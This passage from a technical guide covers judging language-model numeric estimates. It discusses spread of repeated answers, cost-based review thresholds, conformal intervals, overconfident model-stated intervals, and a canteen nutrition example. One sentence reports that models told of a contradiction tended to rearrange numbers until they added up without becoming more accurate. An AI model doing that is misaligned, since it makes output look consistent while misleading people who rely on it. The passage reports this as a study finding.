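Some of these failures leave signs that a user can look for without reference values:

| Failure | Repeated answers | Further signs |
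|---|---|---|
| The model repeats an error | Close together | The average shifts with a new wording or a new photograph of the same item, or related estimates contradict each other |
| Several models share an error | Close together, within and between models | Related estimates contradict each other in the same way for every model |
| Random error around an accurate centre | Far apart, usually in one cluster | Separate batches of runs have nearly the same median, which also survives a change of wording |
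| The question has several valid readings | Often in separate clusters | The saved answers mention different units, dates or definitions, and a clearer question removes most of the spread |
| The model settles on an unintended reading | Close together | Asked to state its definition, the model gives one that the user did not intend |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Far apart | A clearer question leaves the spread almost unchanged |

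Wang and colleagues' study of meal photographs showed the first sign in the table, since two images of the same meal could have different average estimates. A stable median is weaker evidence than the other signs, because a model's median can be stable and still be wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues tested a systematic way to find contradictions. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and asked about the two separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so the check can detect an error even when the correct answer is unknown. When two models both accepted a false claim in their written answers, the check exposed 30 to 78 percent of these cases.

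A similar check for the burns is to ask in separate conversations what percentage of the photograph is burned and what percentage is not. If the average answers are 30 and 85 percent, they add up to 115, so at least one is off by at least 7.5 points. But a model that estimates a 10 percent burn as 17 percent, and the rest of the photograph as 83 percent, would pass.

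## Setting thresholds, intervals and follow-up checks

Whether to use an estimate with a given spread depends on how much harm a bad estimate would do, how much work a check would take, and how often estimates with that spread are bad. Measuring that frequency requires labelled examples, meaning items with reference values.

### Choosing a threshold from labelled examples

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for sending doubtful readings of bank statements and invoices to a person, and it applies equally well to estimates. Let $p$ be the probability that an estimate is bad, $L$ the loss from accepting a bad one, $r$ the cost of a review and $e$ the share of reviewed estimates that are still bad afterwards. Accepting the estimate costs $pL$ on average, and reviewing it costs $r + eL$. Review is therefore cheaper when

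$$p > e + \frac{r}{L}$$

In an invented example, a hospital canteen wants the carbohydrate in each of its dishes and counts an estimate as bad if it is more than 10 grams off. A bad estimate costs $20 on average, a review costs $2, and reviewers leave 5 percent of estimates wrong. Review pays when the probability of a bad estimate exceeds $0.05 + 2/20 = 15$ percent. The canteen has reference values for 200 dishes, runs each dish five times, and sorts the dishes by the standard deviation of the five answers:

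| Spread | Dishes | Bad estimates | Share bad | Cost of accepting all | Cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 g | 40 | 2 | 5% | $40 | $120 |
| 1 to 2 g | 40 | 3 | 7.5% | $60 | $120 |
| 2 to 3 g | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | $100 | $120 |
| 3 to 5 g | 40 | 10 | 25% | $200 | $120 |
| Over 5 g | 40 | 18 | 45% | $360 | $120 |

Accepting estimates with a spread of up to 3 grams and reviewing the rest costs $440, compared with $600 for reviewing everything and $760 for accepting everything.

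Looking at each band separately is important because reliable dishes can keep the overall share of bad estimates low even when one band is unreliable. With a threshold of 5 grams, 20 of the 160 accepted estimates would be bad, or 12.5 percent, which is below the 15 percent limit, but a quarter of the estimates in the 3-to-5-gram band are bad.

The canteen then tests the 3-gram threshold on another 200 labelled dishes. It accepts 118 estimates, of which 14 are bad, and reviews the other 82. The cost is $14 \times 20 + 82 \times 3 = 526$ dollars. This is less than the $600 for reviewing everything but more than the $440 from the first set, as expected, since the threshold was chosen to suit that set. Of the accepted estimates, 12 percent are bad, with a 95 percent interval of 7 to 19 percent, so it remains somewhat uncertain whether accepting them is cheaper than reviewing them.

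If the result had been worse, the canteen would have needed new dishes to test a lower threshold. Under Lonkar's framework, a system does not qualify for automatic use if no threshold meets the requirements.

Some risk can remain even when a test finds no bad estimates. If $n$ independent accepted estimates include no bad ones, the 95 percent upper limit on the true share of bad estimates is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This limit is 7.2 percent for 40 estimates, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 2,995. Lonkar warns that related items make the real uncertainty larger. For example, twenty nutrients of one food provide less evidence than one nutrient of twenty foods.

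*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when there are more doubtful estimates than reviewers can handle, the cheapest policy is to review the items with the largest expected saving, which are not always the ones with the widest spread. Suppose a dish for diabetic patients has a 10 percent chance of a bad estimate, which would cost \$100. Reviewing it lowers the expected cost from \$10 to \$7, a saving of \$3. For an ordinary dish with a 25 percent chance of a \$20 loss, review lowers the expected cost from \$5 to \$3, a saving of only \$2, so the diabetic dish should go first.

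### Why a cutoff does not carry over

The canteen's 3-gram threshold works for this model but may not work for another, which could have much larger systematic errors at the same spread. Suppose the systematic errors of two models follow normal distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 3 grams for model A and 8 grams for model B. For a dish whose answers have a standard deviation of 2 grams from either model, the average of five runs is off by more than 10 grams about 0.1 percent of the time with model A and 21 percent of the time with model B. The canteen should therefore accept the estimate from A and review the one from B.

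A cutoff on the CV does not enforce an absolute tolerance, since a CV of 10 percent is a standard deviation of 2 grams for a soup with 20 grams of carbohydrate and 12 grams for a pasta dish with 120. Any cutoff needs resetting when the temperature or the number of runs changes, because both affect the measured spread.

Izzard and colleagues describe the cutoff in their nutrition study, a confidence score of 0.90 (a robust CV of about 0.11), as a shared default and caution that it does not imply the same error rate for every kind of field. Someone who uses it for solubility or burn size therefore can't tell from the cutoff what share of the estimates will be bad. Even on the same task with the same model, two users should choose different cutoffs if they differ in how much harm a bad estimate does or how much work a check takes.

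### Why the range of answers is not a confidence interval

It is tempting to report the lowest and highest of five answers as the limits within which the truth probably lies. But the range describes where the model's answers fall. It contains the median of the model's own answer distribution 94 percent of the time, because it misses only if all five answers land on the same side of that median, which has a probability of $2 \times 0.5^5$, or 6 percent. How often it contains the true value depends on the systematic error. For normally distributed answers, the probabilities are:

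| Systematic error, in standard deviations of the answers | Range of 5 runs contains the truth | Range of 20 runs contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 58% | 97% |
| 2 | 11% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |

Running the model more times widens the range, but nobody can tell from the answers which row of the table applies. Large systematic errors are also common. In Claude Fable 5's burn estimates, 91 percent of the squared error was systematic. If both kinds of error were normally distributed in that proportion, with the same spread for every photograph, the range of five answers would contain the true value for only about 28 percent of photographs.

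### Conformal calibration

An interval for the truth has to take its width from errors measured against reference values. Conformal calibration does this without assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution or any other known shape. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, called split-conformal. For repeated estimates, it works as follows:

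1. Collect $n$ labelled items of the same kind as the ones to estimate.
2. Run the model on each item exactly as for new items, with the same prompt, settings and number of runs, and take the median.
3. Calculate each item's score, which is the distance between its median and its reference value.
4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. For 90 percent intervals, find the score in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounding up, and call it $q$.
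5. For each new item, report the median $\pm\, q$.

With 99 calibration items, the position is $0.9 \times 100 = 90$, so $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If the new item comes from the same source as the calibration items, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 90, in which case its reference value lies inside the interval. This holds for both random and systematic errors, because the scores include both.

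The calculation also determines the smallest usable calibration set. The required position cannot exceed $n$, so a 90 percent interval needs at least 9 items, a 95 percent interval needs at least 19, and a 99 percent interval needs at least 99.

The basic version gives every item an interval of the same width, even if one item's answers are identical and another's are far apart. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014), in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, give narrower intervals to predictions they expect to be more accurate. They predicted house prices in areas of Boston from the prices in similar areas, and one of their measures of expected accuracy was the standard deviation of those prices. With 99 calibration items, this reduced the median width of the 90 percent intervals from about $13,700 to $11,100, while the share of true prices outside the intervals stayed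 at about 9.5 percent.

The spread of repeated answers can play the same role. The score in step 3 becomes

$$\text{score} = \frac{|\text{median} - \text{reference value}|}{\text{spread} + c}$$

where $c$ is a constant that the user fixes in advance. If a dish has a median of 52 grams, a spread of 3 and a reference value of 60, and $c = 1$, its score is $8/(3+1) = 2$. The quantile $q$ again comes from the sorted scores, and the interval for a new item is

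$$\text{median} \pm q \times (\text{spread} + c)$$

Suppose the 90th smallest of 99 scores is $q = 3.2$. A new dish with a median of 40 grams and a spread of 2 then gets an interval of $40 \pm 3.2 \times 3$, or 30.4 to 49.6 grams. Two other dishes with the same median show the effect of the spread:

| Median | Spread | Half-width | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 g | 0 g | 3.2 g | 36.8 to 43.2 g |
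| 40 g | 2 g | 9.6 g | 30.4 to 49.6 g |
| 40 g | 8 g | 28.8 g | 11.2 to 68.8 g |

The constant $c$ is necessary because repeated answers are often identical. Without it, an item with no spread and any error would have an infinite score, and ten such items among the 99 would make $q$ infinite and every interval useless. But a constant much larger than the spread gives all items intervals of nearly the same width, as *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) points out. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the equivalent of setting $c$ to half the typical spread, which is a reasonable starting point. Anyone who wants to tune $c$ should do so on items outside the calibration set.

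Scaling the intervals by spread helps only if spread is related to error. Otherwise, the intervals still have the right coverage on average, but they are too narrow for items with consistent answers and too wide for items with scattered answers, so unscaled intervals are better. If a model's estimates are nearly all too high, correcting them by a constant before calibration also makes the intervals narrower.

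### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

The 90 percent is an average over items. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example in which 90 percent of people belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. If the intervals always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, overall coverage is exactly 90 percent. In the canteen, group B might be regional dishes the model has little information about.

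The same problem arises when someone uses only the items with narrow intervals. Coverage may be 90 percent over all the dishes but only 75 percent among those with the most consistent answers, if they include dishes where the model repeats the same mistake. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calculating coverage separately for groups of items and for intervals of different widths. If coverage is too low for dishes with little spread, a larger $c$ will widen those intervals. If coverage is too low for regional dishes, the canteen can calibrate them separately, which takes more reference values.

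The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a single set can fall below the target. With 99 items and a 90 percent target, the true coverage falls between about 83 and 95 percent for 95 percent of calibration sets. With 1,000 items, it is typically between 88 and 92 percent, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider that many items sufficient for most purposes. Few projects will have 1,000 reference values, so an interval based on 99 should be read as covering roughly 90 percent.

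The reasoning behind step 4 fails if new items differ from the calibration items. For example, calibrating on supermarket foods is little help in judging estimates for restaurant meals. The reasoning also fails if the model changes, and a provider may update a model without changing the name that users request. The only protection is to repeat the calibration after each known update and occasionally check a few new items against reference values.

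### Intervals that models state themselves

Asking the model for an interval takes one request and no reference values, but the intervals are usually much too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs are Overconfident* using FermiEval, a benchmark of order-of-magnitude questions from the Science Olympiad, a competition for school students. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about $10^{13}$). The benchmark has 500 training questions and 500 test questions, and every answer is a whole power of ten. The main experiments used three small commercial models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model, which the paper calls Grok-3-mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another.

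The models' 99 percent intervals contained the true answer only about 65 percent of the time on average. Asking for higher confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the true answer 63 percent of the time when the prompt asked for 90 percent confidence, 59 percent when it asked for 95 and 64 percent when it asked for 99.

Epstein and colleagues then applied conformal calibration. Their score is the distance by which the truth lies outside the stated interval, and they moved both ends of each new interval outward by the required quantile of these scores. Coverage rose to nearly the requested level for all three models. Wide intervals can achieve high coverage without being useful, so the team also calculated the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width:

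$$\text{width} + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance outside the interval}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the allowed share of misses, and lower scores are better. At the 99 percent level, $\alpha$ is 0.01, so missing by one order of magnitude adds as much to the score as widening the interval by 200 orders of magnitude. Calibration lowered the average score by 25 percent for 90 percent intervals and by 59 percent for 99 percent intervals (the paper's abstract gives 54 percent).

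These headline results are for intervals that the models stated. The method could also be applied to intervals taken from repeated samples, such as the 5th to 95th percentiles of many answers, but Epstein and colleagues did not test this because of the cost. In the closest experiment they ran, GPT-4o mini had to reply with a bare integer, and they read the probabilities of the possible first tokens. Repeated one-number answers would be draws from roughly that distribution. Intervals built from these probabilities contained the true value 85, 89 and 90 percent of the time at the 90, 95 and 99 percent levels. This coverage is much better than that of the stated intervals, but it again levelled off, as one would expect if some systematic errors lie far outside the range of the model's answers.

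Epstein and colleagues propose a hypothesis they call the perception tunnel to explain the overconfidence. In each request, the model behaves as if it had access to only a random slice of its own distribution, containing a fraction $\beta$ of the total probability. A 99 percent interval for the slice contains only $0.99\beta$ of the full distribution, so coverage can't exceed $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.65$, coverage at the three levels would be 59, 62 and 64 percent, close to GPT-4o mini's results. If the hypothesis is right, a user could request a 90 percent interval many times and form a new interval from the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

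The paper presents the idea as an assumption and does not test it against other explanations. One alternative is that the intervals are often centred on the wrong value. In *CausalDS* (2026), twelve models estimated causal effects from data. Some of their intervals missed because they were too narrow around a good estimate, and others because the estimate itself was far off. Combining many stated intervals would not correct an estimate that is wrong every time.

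Newer and larger models are also overconfident. In *CausalDS*, models' 95 percent intervals contained the true value 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-6 Astra's did so 46 percent of the time. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) had 11 models search news articles and forecast 1,000 quantities. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79 percent coverage with intervals meant to reach 90 percent. Most models exceeded 80 percent when the true value was between 1 and 10 but fell below 65 percent when it was over 100,000, so using one calibration for all sizes would probably leave the intervals for the largest quantities too narrow.

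Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95 percent intervals contained the true value between 9 and 44 percent of the time, and more reasoning effort did not consistently raise this coverage. Conformal calibration, with each error divided by the width of the stated interval, brought coverage close to 95 percent for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

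Each combination had its own calibration set of at most 30 questions. For 30 questions, the position in step 4 is $0.95 \times 31 = 29.45$, which rounds up to 30, so the largest score in the set determines the width of every new interval. One badly wrong answer could make all of them very wide. The coverage still holds, but someone who wants narrow intervals needs more labelled questions.

### Checks from outside the repeated answers

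Consistent errors need a check that does not depend on the spread. The nutrition pipeline of Izzard and colleagues first settles the values that did not pass the stopping rule, using web searches and, where a search fails, people.

The program then checks the whole record for an ingredient, including values whose repeated answers agreed. The parts of a nutrient should add up to its total, and the main nutrients cannot weigh more than the food. When the numbers nearly add up, the program adjusts all of them by the smallest percentage that makes them consistent. Suppose the total is 100 grams and its two parts are 60 grams each. Raising the total and lowering the parts by the same fraction $\varepsilon$ gives

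$$100(1+\varepsilon) = 120(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{20}{220} \approx 9.1\%$$

The total becomes 109.1 grams and each part 54.5 grams. The program accepts adjustments of up to 15 percent. If the mismatch is larger, it sends the record to a model, which must repair it using newly found web evidence. If that fails, the record goes to a person.

The pipeline sends contradictions about whether a nutrient is present straight to the web search, without trying the adjustment first. For instance, a food cannot contain saturated fat but no fat, and changing a zero to a small positive number would turn an alcohol-free food into one with alcohol. The pipeline requires web evidence because, in early trials, models told about a contradiction without such evidence tended to rearrange the numbers until they added up, without making them more accurate. Izzard and colleagues have not yet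 compared the two kinds of repair in a controlled test.

The drop in median error, from 31.9 percent for the median of the repeated answers to 10.1 percent for the pipeline, was uneven across the 948 nutrient values compared:

| Nutrients | Median of repeated answers | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamins | 53.1% | 15.0% |
| Amino acids | 39.9% | 8.1% |
| Fatty acids | 50.0% | 30.3% |
| Minerals | 16.7% | 8.0% |
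| Macronutrients | 4.9% | 7.6% |

Macronutrients, such as protein, fat and carbohydrate, were the exception. The model's estimates for them were already accurate, and adjusting them to match less reliable values for their parts probably made some of them less accurate. A program could avoid this by making smaller adjustments to values that were accurate in past tests.

The pipeline cost about $1.00 per ingredient, compared with $0.14 for asking about each field once. But single answers had a typical median error of 38 percent, and collecting 50 answers per nutrient to get the 31.9 percent figure would cost about $7 per ingredient at the same price per call. Outside evidence was therefore a much better use of money than more repetition.

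The study does not show how much of the improvement came from the web searches, the arithmetic or the filtering by spread. The web searches may have had an advantage because they could find the public sources that supplied the reference values, such as the US Department of Agriculture's food database. The accuracy of 42 percent of the pipeline's nutrient values is unknown because there were no reference values for them.

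Web access can make estimates worse. In a small experiment by Hobor and colleagues, it increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140 percent and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77 percent. The models had to estimate unpublished statistics calculated from raw data, so a search could easily return a similar but different figure. Searching makes more sense for a quantity that someone has measured and published under the same definition.

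### One dish from first query to decision

The canteen adds a mushroom risotto to its menu and needs to know how much carbohydrate is in a portion. A program prompts the model for "grams of carbohydrate in one 350-gram portion of cooked mushroom risotto, as a single number" in five separate conversations. The answers are 38, 38, 40, 42 and 42. All five are readable and in the right unit.

The median is 40 grams and the standard deviation is 2 grams, below the canteen's threshold of 3. With $q = 3.2$ and $c = 1$ from the calibration dishes, the 90 percent interval is 30.4 to 49.6 grams. Its half-width of 9.6 grams is within the 10-gram tolerance, so the canteen would accept the estimate based on spread alone.

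The program also asks for the portion's protein, fat and energy, five times each. The medians are 10 grams, 14 grams and 450 kilocalories. Carbohydrate and protein supply about 4 kilocalories per gram and fat about 9, so the energy should be close to

$$4 \times 40 + 4 \times 10 + 9 \times 14 = 326 \text{ kilocalories}$$

The parts add up to 326, which is 124 less than the model's own energy estimate of 450. To make the two agree, the program would have to raise every part and lower the total by $124/(450+326)$, or 16 percent. This exceeds the 15 percent limit the canteen took from the nutrition pipeline, so the program sends the dish to a reviewer.

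The arithmetic shows that at least one of the four estimates is wrong, but not which one. The reviewer reads the saved answers and finds that the model assumed 50 grams of dry rice per portion in all five carbohydrate runs, while the kitchen's recipe uses 80 grams. Rice is about 78 percent carbohydrate, so it provides 62 grams, and the onions and other ingredients add about 4. With 66 grams of carbohydrate, the energy comes to 430 kilocalories, close to the model's estimate of 450.

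The canteen rejects the estimate of 40 grams and records 66 grams, with the recipe as the source. The 20 queries cost about 2 cents and the review $2. The reviewer logs the rice assumption so the next version of the question can state the dry weight of the rice. The canteen does not add the risotto to the calibration set, because that set should contain randomly chosen dishes, and this one has a reference value only because its estimate looked suspicious.
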